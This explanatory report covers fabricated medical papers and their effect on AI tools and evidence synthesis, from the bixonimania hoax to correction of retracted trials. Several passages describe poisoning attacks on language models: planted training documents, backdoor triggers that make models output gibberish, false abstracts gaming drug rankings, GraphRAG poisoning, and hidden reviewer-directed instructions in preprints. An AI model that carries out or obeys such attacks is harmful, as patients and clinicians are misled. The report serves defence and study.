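*Nature* published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later, Preprints.org replaced the false trial with a page titled *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). The page gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". The trial had been online for 23 months. The server has also taken down the first paper.

The chatbots' answers have changed since 2024, but not steadily. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in early 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, then described it as real a few days later. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. Several chatbots have given correct answers since the *Nature* report, but they can now find news stories and an encyclopedia entry about the hoax, so their improvement may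 be due more to better search results than to better judgement.

### Why bixonimania was an easy test

*Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies*, a journal article from August 2026, states that the experiment "demonstrated this vulnerability directly". The experiment did show that planted papers can get past a preprint server, a journal and several commercial chatbots, but not how easily the same method would work for a false claim about a real disease.

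A chatbot that searched for bixonimania could find only what the team had written, because no doctor had heard of the condition or published anything to contradict it. Researchers call such a gap a data void. A planted paper on a common vaccine would have to compete with thousands of genuine ones, and the experiment doesn't show how it would fare.

The experiment also had no comparison group. Chatbots sometimes describe made-up things as if they were real, so a few might have described bixonimania even if the team had published nothing. A better design would invent 20 diseases, publish papers about ten of them chosen at random, and ask the same questions about all 20. If chatbots described 70% of the published diseases as real and 45% of the others, publication would explain only 25 percentage points. The accounts in Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American also give examples of wrong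 answers, but not how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots answered correctly.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the project largely as a lesson about training data, and mentions Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The dates suggest that at least the first answers came from web search instead. Developers usually need months to train, test and release a model, so a chatbot in use in April 2024 is very unlikely to have learned a word that first appeared in March. The first paper was online for only the last five days of April, and the second didn't exist yet. Any answer given before the first paper went online must have come from the blog posts or from the wording of the question. Later models may well have learned the word in training.

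### Ethical objections

The team put false medical papers where they could mislead people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Careful readers could tell from the jokes that the papers were fake, but someone using a chatbot never saw the jokes. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that doctors often confuse the condition with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. A person with an infected eye who believed this might put off treatment.

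Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the project as harmless as possible. She also argues that people with worse motives could use the same method, which is a fair reason to test whether it works.

A private test would have avoided most of the risk. Gyevnár and colleagues, for example, kept their altered datasets where only the agents under test could find them. But a private test can't show whether a real server or journal would let a false paper through. Leaving the papers up for so long is harder to defend. If the team had withdrawn them in the summer of 2024, it would already have had its main result, but would not have learned that a journal would publish a reference to them.

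### False claims in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested false claims that competed with accurate information. They replaced a tiny part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model. They then trained models on the clean and altered versions, and reviewers judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

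Replacing 0.001% of the training text was enough to make harmful answers more common. In one test, the team placed about 2,000 false articles on vaccines among 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The increase was modest, and the model was tiny by current standards, with only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Still, the false articles had to compete with everything else in the Pile about vaccines, so the study is much better evidence than bixonimania that planted text can change answers about a real subject.

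The altered models did just as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. These are mostly multiple-choice exams covering all of medicine, so damage to one topic barely affects the total. If ten of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the altered model gets five more of them wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points. A model can also pick the right option in an exam and still write something false in reply to an open question. Developers should ask open questions about subjects that somebody has a motive to distort, such as vaccines or an expensive new drug, and compare the answers with those from earlier versions of the model.

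Alber and colleagues also built a filter, which checks the model's answers and leaves the training data alone. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". The filter works in three steps:

1. It picks out the medical terms in an answer.
2. It rewrites each claim as a link between two terms.
3. It looks for that link in the graph, and flags the claim if the link is missing.

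The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. From these two figures, the share of its flags that were correct (its precision) must have been about 80%:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

As with paper-mill screening, a smaller share of flags would be correct in everyday use. If half of the test passages were harmful, the filter must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the sound ones. At that false-alarm rate, if 1% of answers were harmful, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

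### Whether larger models are safer

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. About 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular use.

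Those documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The rest of the training data hardly ever mentions the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the planted documents. A false claim about a vaccine, by contrast, competes with genuine text about that vaccine, and a larger dataset contains more of that text. For such claims, the number of false documents needed might therefore grow with the dataset.

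A large model might train on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in the vaccine test. If the effect depends on the false articles' share of the training data, an attacker would need about 300,000 of them to match that test, rather than 2,000 if it depends on their number. Somebody might notice 300,000. Neither study settles this for factual claims. I would guess that the answer depends on the subject, since a new drug or a rare disease has little genuine text to outweigh the false articles, and bixonimania had none.

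### Drug rankings and search indexes

Much of the concern about planted papers in medicine goes back to a 2024 study by Yang, Xu and colleagues. Researchers looking for new uses for old drugs sometimes use software that reads millions of abstracts, builds a knowledge graph from them and ranks drugs by their relevance to a disease. The team built a system called Scorpius that writes a plausible false abstract to promote a chosen drug for a chosen disease. According to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), a single planted abstract per drug was enough to move 71.3% of the promoted drugs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

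The abstracts also scored better than ChatGPT's on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. A good score makes a fake harder to detect by its style, but it doesn't show that a pharmacologist would believe the claim. Researchers would normally read the literature and run experiments on a highly ranked drug before anyone took it, so the most likely harm is wasted research.

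Scorpius is a more serious problem for the filter that Alber and colleagues proposed. The filter compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, so it works only if the graph is right, and a graph that software builds from abstracts can take in the same false papers as the model.

Later work studies the indexes behind AI search. Some search systems, known as GraphRAG, turn documents into a graph and search that. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes an attack that kept working as the researchers built the graph from more text. A larger graph has more connections, so one false passage could affect more questions. The tests used general-knowledge questions, and success rates in medicine may differ, but an operator shouldn't count on genuine papers to dilute a planted one. With ordinary search, too, research agents have often adopted a false conclusion after finding a single planted document.

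False claims seem more likely to get past safety filters when they are written in clinical language. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts. Safety filters could not reliably separate fabricated claims from true ones when the claims used familiar clinical language. The study put the false claims in prompts rather than in a search index, but a planted paper would use the same language.

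### Planted text outside the laboratory

Some authors have written papers to influence AI systems. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, by authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The authors apparently wanted to influence peer review, but an appraisal tool in a systematic review could read the same instructions.

The best-known case of large-scale planting involves political news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) used different questions and found a rate of 5%. They concluded that chatbots cited such sites mainly when better sources were scarce,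 which fits what happened with bixonimania.

Companies planted misleading papers long before chatbots existed. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010), Adriane Fugh-Berman used court documents to show how the drug company Wyeth commissioned ghostwritten articles that played down the risks of hormone replacement therapy. Wyeth was trying to persuade doctors, but AI tools now search the same journals.

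False findings can also spread without anyone planning it. In August 2025, the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed the images came from a 2015 satirical paper on the same imaginary condition, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

False clinical studies planted to change AI answers would be very hard to count, because such a study could look exactly like a paper-mill product and differ only in its author's motive. A defender can take the same precautions against both.

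### Choosing between defences

The table compares four defences on bixonimania and on the invented trial of drug X, assuming that the trial appeared in a respectable journal.

| Defence | Bixonimania | Invented trial of drug X | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only peer-reviewed papers | Works until the *Cureus* article | Fails | Delays new findings |
| Check claims against curated knowledge | Works | Works only if nobody has linked the drug to delirium before | Flags genuine discoveries |
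| Require independent corroboration | Works if the tool counts separate data, not documents | Works until a second false trial appears | Waits for replication |
| Log and remove documents | Works once someone exposes the hoax | Works once someone exposes the trial | No protection until then |

### Admission rules

The first bixonimania paper contained jokes that would have led anyone who read it to the end to reject it, but a serious forger won't include them. Facts outside the manuscript are harder to fake, so a preprint server can check whether the university exists, whether it confirms that the authors work there, and whether the trial's registration and ethics approval match the paper. Asteria Horizon University, the fictional employer of the bixonimania authors, would have failed the first check. These checks take staff time, and they can shut out independent researchers or people at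 small institutions that aren't in any register.

An index operator could also wait, for example, six months before admitting a new preprint. That rule would have blocked the Surgisphere preprint on ivermectin. But waiting helps only if someone examines the paper in the meantime, and the bixonimania papers stayed up for almost two years. Waiting can also keep a life-saving result from doctors. In June 2020, the UK's RECOVERY trial team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third, and posted a preprint within a week. A tool with a six-month wait would have left that preprint out until December.

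A reasonable compromise is to keep preprints in a separate part of the index. The tool would search that part only when a user asks for the latest research, and would say in the answer that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

Training data need different rules because developers collect so much text from the open web. Alber and colleagues searched the Pile for 60 medical concepts and found that about 27% of the mentions were in parts with little human moderation, such as Common Crawl. Taking medical text only from curated sources would keep out false papers planted on the open web, although one such source, PubMed, also contains paper-mill articles.

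Web pages can also change after someone has approved them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al.) discusses recording a digital fingerprint of each file when it is approved, so that a developer can reject any copy that doesn't match. This takes little computation, but the developer loses every page whose owner has made a harmless edit.

### Filtering against curated knowledge

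A developer can apply a knowledge-graph filter to training text and retrieved papers as well as to answers. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) examines this approach for chatbot responses. The filter has a serious gap for evidence synthesis, because a simple link in a graph doesn't record the size of an effect. If the graph already contains "drug X – prevents – delirium", an invented trial reporting that drug X halves the risk of delirium will pass the filter, and the pooled effect will be wrong.

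The filter also can't tell a fake from a real discovery that is newer than the graph. In June 2020, it would have flagged the dexamethasone result. Flagged claims should therefore go to a person for review, not be deleted automatically. Specialists have to keep the graph up to date, which is expensive, and they should read the study behind each new link before adding it. Letting software add links automatically would expose the graph to the attack that Scorpius demonstrated.

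### Requiring corroboration

A tool can require a second source before presenting a claim as established, but how well this works depends largely on what counts as a second source. By the end of 2024, bixonimania had appeared in two blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed article. All five traced back to one team, and the first preprint cited a page on the team's own Medium account as the work of a "Bixonimania Research Foundation". A tool that counted documents would have found plenty of support for the condition, although there were no separate groups of real patients to count.

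Software can compare author lists, registration numbers and citations, and trace each claim back to the study where it first appeared. Two trials by the same investigator shouldn't count as independent if that investigator's work is in doubt.

Waiting for corroboration does the most harm when a second study is slow to arrive. Researchers working with the World Health Organization published a meta-analysis of seven steroid trials in early September 2020, about 11 weeks after the RECOVERY announcement. A tool that withheld the RECOVERY result until then would have kept an effective treatment from its users for most of the summer. For a rare disease, a second trial may never happen. It is better for the tool to report the finding at once, state clearly that it comes from one trial, and require corroboration before recommending a change in treatment.

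### Logging and removal

Some planted papers will pass every check, so an operator needs a log to find them later. The log should record each document's source, version, fingerprint and date of admission, and which documents the model received for each answer. Storing ten 100-byte document identifiers for each of OpenEvidence's 271 million questions would take only about 271 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a greater concern than storage because clinicians' questions may describe patients, so the operator should store the identifiers separately from the questions.

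The operator has to remove every copy, including blog posts, earlier versions and archived pages, but should keep the withdrawal notice so that a tool can find it and show users that the content was fabricated. Without the notice, a tool that finds nothing about bixonimania may rely on what its model learned in training, which could include the hoax.

Strict admission rules are easier to justify for training data than for a search index, because deleting a paper later doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Waiting a few months before training on new papers also makes little difference to users if the tool can still find new research by searching.

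## Correcting reviews, guidelines and AI tools after a study is exposed

When someone shows that a study is false, every review, guideline and AI answer that relied on it may also be wrong. No single organisation is responsible for finding and correcting them all, so the work falls to several groups, which often wait for one another to act.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Journal | Investigate, publish a clear notice and send it to the databases |
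| Database | Label the study promptly and alert the authors of papers that cite it |
| Review authors | Rerun the analysis without the study, then correct the review or confirm that its conclusions still hold |
| Guideline body | Find recommendations that depend on the study, or on a review that pooled it, and revise them if necessary |
| AI tool maker | Remove or label the study, correct the affected answers and tell users |
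| Clinician | Look for a revised recommendation and reconsider the treatment of affected patients |

The first four rows largely follow the recommendations in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019). The last two apply the same idea to AI tools and patient care. A clinician shouldn't stop a treatment just because a journal has retracted one trial of it, since other trials may support it.

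The delays start with journals. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that journals take a median of 22.1 months to issue a first correction after someone reports a concern. In the audit of animal studies of brain haemorrhage, Aquarius and colleagues found that journals had corrected, retracted or publicly flagged 86 of the 243 problematic papers by July 2025.

Even after a retraction, a paper loses influence slowly. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* cites a finding that citations fall by only 6.9% a year after retraction. At that rate, they would take almost ten years to halve. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* reports that over 94% of citations of retracted papers in biomedicine don't mention the retraction, so most researchers who cite these papers don't seem to know they were retracted.

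### Few reviews and guidelines get corrected

Avenell and colleagues studied 12 trials by one Japanese research group, which reported that various drugs and vitamins prevented hip fractures in people with stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. By August 2016, 68 reviews, guidelines and reports of other trials had cited at least one of these trials. Journals retracted all 12 between June 2016 and April 2019. By November 2018, when ten of the retractions were at least a year old, Avenell and colleagues could find only one of the 68 publications that its authors had reassessed and corrected.

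That figure slightly overstates the failure, because 32 of the 68 were reports of other trials and four were reviews that had left out the suspect data. Of the remaining 32 reviews and guidelines, 13 would probably have different findings without the 12 trials. Even so, only one of those 13 was corrected. Databases were also slow to mark the retractions, and by July 2019 only seven of the 12 trials were labelled as retracted in both PubMed and Ovid Medline.

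The corrected publication, a 2006 meta-analysis of vitamin K, had reported an odds ratio for hip fracture of 0.23 (0.12 to 0.47), which suggested a very large benefit. Without three of the retracted trials, the odds ratio was 0.30 (0.05 to 1.74), so the remaining trials can't show whether vitamin K helps. The 2006 paper already included this result as a sensitivity analysis. But Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guidelines cited the paper as their only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, without mentioning the sensitivity analysis. The correction appeared in 2018.

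Correcting a review can't undo all the harm. Eight later trials cited the group's work as part of their justification. One of them gave B vitamins or placebo to 2,919 people and found no effect on fractures. Avenell and colleagues also found no trials in which other groups tested bisphosphonates, a common class of bone drugs, in these patients. The false results may have made such trials seem unnecessary.

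*The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022) looked at 98 retracted trials from many research groups and checked the web pages of reviews and guidelines that had used those trials as evidence.

| When the review or guideline came out | Corrected by October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Reviews published before the retraction | 6 of 130 (5%) |
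| Guidelines published before the retraction | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Reviews and guidelines that used an already retracted trial without caution | 0 of 77 |

The 11% comes from only 18 guidelines, so it is too uncertain to show that guideline bodies do better than review authors. When authors did make a correction, it came a median of 962.5 days after the retraction, or more than two and a half years. The 77 publications in the last row are harder to excuse, because they came out a median of 871 days after the retraction. The problem has continued since then. In VITALITY, 38% of the affected reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, and most of the affected reviews carried no correction.

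Telling authors about the problem helps less than one might expect. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues emailed authors whose 86 reviews and guidelines had cited retracted trials by the Japanese group, randomly assigning the publications to different kinds of alert. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while copying in the journal editor made no clear difference. Neither change led to more corrections.

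A year later, only nine publications had been corrected, although removing the retracted trials would probably have changed the findings of about half. Every publication in the trial received an alert, so the trial can't show how many authors would have made corrections without one. Avenell and colleagues conclude that publishers should mark affected reviews until their authors resolve the concern.

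### Cochrane's new procedure

Cochrane adopted a similar approach in June 2026. It now checks the studies in its published reviews against the Retraction Watch database and adds an editorial note when it finds a retracted study. According to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*, just under 1% of more than 9,500 Cochrane reviews include retracted papers in their analyses.

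Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* sets out six steps for the review's authors:

1. Confirm that the review included the retracted study as evidence and didn't just cite it.
2. Look for notices on the other included studies, and assess all the retracted ones together.
3. Work out what share of the data came from them.
4. Rerun any meta-analysis without them.
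5. Rate the certainty of the evidence again.
6. Decide whether the conclusions still hold.

An editor then updates the note or retracts the review. The Committee on Publication Ethics advises editors to retract a review if they no longer have confidence in its conclusions because of retracted or corrected studies.

Cochrane sets no numerical threshold for retracting a review because its advisers disagreed. Some thought it was enough for 15% of the review's data to come from a retracted study, while others wanted more than 50%. The fabricated trial in the earlier worked example had 29% of the weight, so it would meet the first threshold but not the second, even though removing it eliminated the apparent benefit. The change in the result is therefore a better guide than the share of data alone.

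Cochrane tested the procedure on a review of antioxidants for women with fertility problems. The review included seven retracted studies, four of them in the main analysis. The odds ratio for pregnancy was 1.65 (1.43 to 1.89) with those four and 1.47 (1.18 to 1.82) without them. If 20% of untreated women became pregnant, removing the four trials would reduce the estimated benefit from about 92 extra pregnancies per 1,000 women to 69. The assessors decided that the review's conclusions still held.

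The example also shows why the second step matters. Removing one of the four trials raised the odds ratio to 1.89, while removing any one of the other three lowered it. However, the odds ratio of 1.47 with all four removed may not be comparable with the original. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to pool odds ratios, uses the trials' patient numbers and closely reproduces the results of removing each trial separately, but it gives about 1.56 when all four are removed. The confidence interval without the four trials is also wider than their loss would explain, so that analysis may have used a different statistical model.

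The procedure is still slow. Someone flagged four retracted papers in the antioxidant review in December 2023, and Cochrane added its first note a year later. In March 2026, a further note said the retracted studies would be removed in the next update. Cochrane doesn't let authors just delete a study, because they may also need to change the statistical model, the certainty ratings and the text. A new publication date without a new search would also make the review look more current than it is. These are good reasons for a full update, but readers have to rely on the note until the update appears.

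The procedure also doesn't apply to suspect studies that journals haven't retracted, and it covers only Cochrane reviews, which contained 17% of the affected meta-analyses in VITALITY.

### Repairing an AI tool

A journal can attach a correction to a published review, and everyone who opens the journal's page will see it. An AI tool writes a new answer each time, so its maker has to correct the material it draws on.

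The operator of an AI tool can delete or label a false study in the search index within minutes, whereas the few reviews that were corrected took a median of more than two years. But the operator also has to find the reviews and guidelines that used the study. In VITALITY, retracted trials that had entered any meta-analysis appeared in about three reviews on average. The operator should label these reviews and guidelines until their authors correct them, delete any stored answers based on the study, and rerun the relevant questions to check whether the claim still appears.

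The only sure way to remove a paper's influence from a trained model is to train the model again without the paper and anything that repeats its claim. Retraining a large model because of one study is far too expensive, so the developer will usually wait to remove the paper until it trains the next model. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it stops producing particular content, but it is hard to confirm that these have worked because the claim may reappear when a user words the question differently. In the meantime, the developer can give the model the retraction notice whenever someone asks about the topic, and check its answers for the false claim.

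If the operator of an AI tool has logged which documents the model received for each answer, it can find the answers that drew on a false study. Nobody can recall an answer that a clinician has already read, acted on or copied into a patient's record, but the operator can rerun the affected questions without the study and contact only the clinicians whose answers changed. For example, OpenEvidence has received 271 million questions. If one in a million of its answers had drawn on the invented trial of drug X, the operator would have about 271 answers to check. A journal doesn't know who has read a review, so operators of AI tools could notify people better than journals do, but only if they keep the logs and use them.

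### Continuously updated evidence databases

In *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, the University of Cambridge researchers who warned about "poisoned literature" argue that many of the AI approaches now in development won't be enough to keep evidence syntheses reliable (Reynolds, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025). They propose a more ambitious solution, a network of "living" databases that cover whole subjects. According to the university, the network would use AI with human oversight to gather and screen new studies continuously, remove compromised ones automatically and recalculate the results.

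The main advantage of a shared database is that one check could serve many reviews. At present, ten teams that include the same false trial may each have to find out that it is false and correct their own review. With a shared database, one decision could update all ten results on the same day.

Such a database would need permanent staff. If it admitted 10,000 trials a year and two people each spent 45 minutes checking every trial with INSPECT-SR, the checks would take 15,000 hours a year, or about nine full-time staff, not counting the time to extract data and update conclusions. That is about as much work as 14 ordinary reviews, so it could be worthwhile if many teams used the database. But the database would need funding every year, whereas most reviews have a fixed budget and an end date.

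A shared database could also spread mistakes. If it admitted a false trial or wrongly removed a genuine one, every result that used the trial would be wrong at once. A company could try to get an unfavourable trial removed by making false complaints about it. *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* (2025) explains that the proposal calls for a decentralised network partly because someone could erase a single giant repository. The proposal also suggests that governments build their own databases to suit regional needs.

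Using several databases protects against shared mistakes only if their checks are independent. If three databases each had a 30% chance of missing a false trial, independent checks would reduce the chance that all three missed it to 2.7%. If they all copied one list of retractions, that chance would still be 30%. Many tools, including Cochrane's, already depend on the Retraction Watch database, so this problem would exist even in a decentralised network.

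Automatic removal is also riskier than automatic labelling. Software can recalculate a pooled effect immediately, but a person still has to reconsider the certainty rating and the recommendation. A safer design would label a suspect study at once, show the result with and without it, and let a person decide whether to remove it. The database would keep every earlier version so that others could reverse a mistake.

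### What guidance and regulations require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which also covers three partner organisations, holds review authors responsible for the whole review, including any mistakes the AI makes. They must justify using a tool, report its name, version and purpose, and disclose any financial interest in it. They should also describe how they checked its output.

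The statement warns that AI tools can fabricate output, but it doesn't discuss fabricated or retracted studies. A team could follow all its advice and still use an accurate tool to extract data from a trial that never took place. Cochrane authors must also follow Cochrane's separate policy on problematic studies, but teams that publish elsewhere may have no such rule.

The RAISE guidance behind the statement is still changing. Slides published by the National Academies show that its three papers came out in their present form in summer 2025, have been updated twice since, and are now under consideration at a journal. In slides from 2026, Flemyng lists five areas to examine when choosing a tool, which are its purpose, training and testing data, validation, ease of use, and transparency. None specifically covers how the tool handles false studies. A team can fill this gap by asking, under validation,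 whether the tool detects retracted studies and what happens after it finds one.

Medical-device laws don't fill the gap either. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that cited the invented trial of drug X could meet this condition, because clinicians could read the paper.

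In the European Union, makers of software that counts as a medical device must monitor it after sale, report serious incidents and correct dangerous faults. These duties could apply if a false study led to harmful advice, but they don't specifically require routine retraction checks. The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to keep training data as free of errors as possible and, where appropriate, protect it from poisoning. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices, and the rule on training data doesn't clearly cover papers that a tool retrieves.

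Until the law is clearer, a hospital can put its own requirements in its contract with the AI vendor. It could ask the vendor to remove or label retracted studies within two working days, keep a log of the documents used for each answer, and tell clinicians when a correction changes the advice they received.

### A record for each study

A short record of each check makes later corrections much easier because it shows why the team kept a study and which results depend on it. The team should decide in its protocol how it will respond to each kind of notice. For example, the protocol for *School food environment interventions for health and sustainability* calls for excluding retracted studies, using the corrected version of any study with an erratum, and considering expressions of concern case by case.

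This is how a team might have recorded the invented trial of drug X:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Study checked | Drug X for delirium after hip surgery; DOI, PubMed ID and registration number of every version |
| Date and reviewers | 12 January 2026; two reviewers, working independently |
| Result | No notice in Retraction Watch or PubMed. INSPECT-SR: serious concerns, because the author reports recruiting 600 patients in 18 months at a hospital that performs 250 hip operations a year. No reply from the author by 12 March |
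| Decision | Excluded from the main analysis; included in a secondary analysis |
| Where used | Secondary analysis of delirium; no recommendation depends on it |
| Trigger for re-checking | A notice on this trial or another by the same author, a reply from the author, or an update of the review; otherwise, the monthly automatic check |

The team should publish these records with the review and add a dated entry after each check, keeping the earlier ones. An AI tool maker can use the same form and link the "where used" field to its log of answers.
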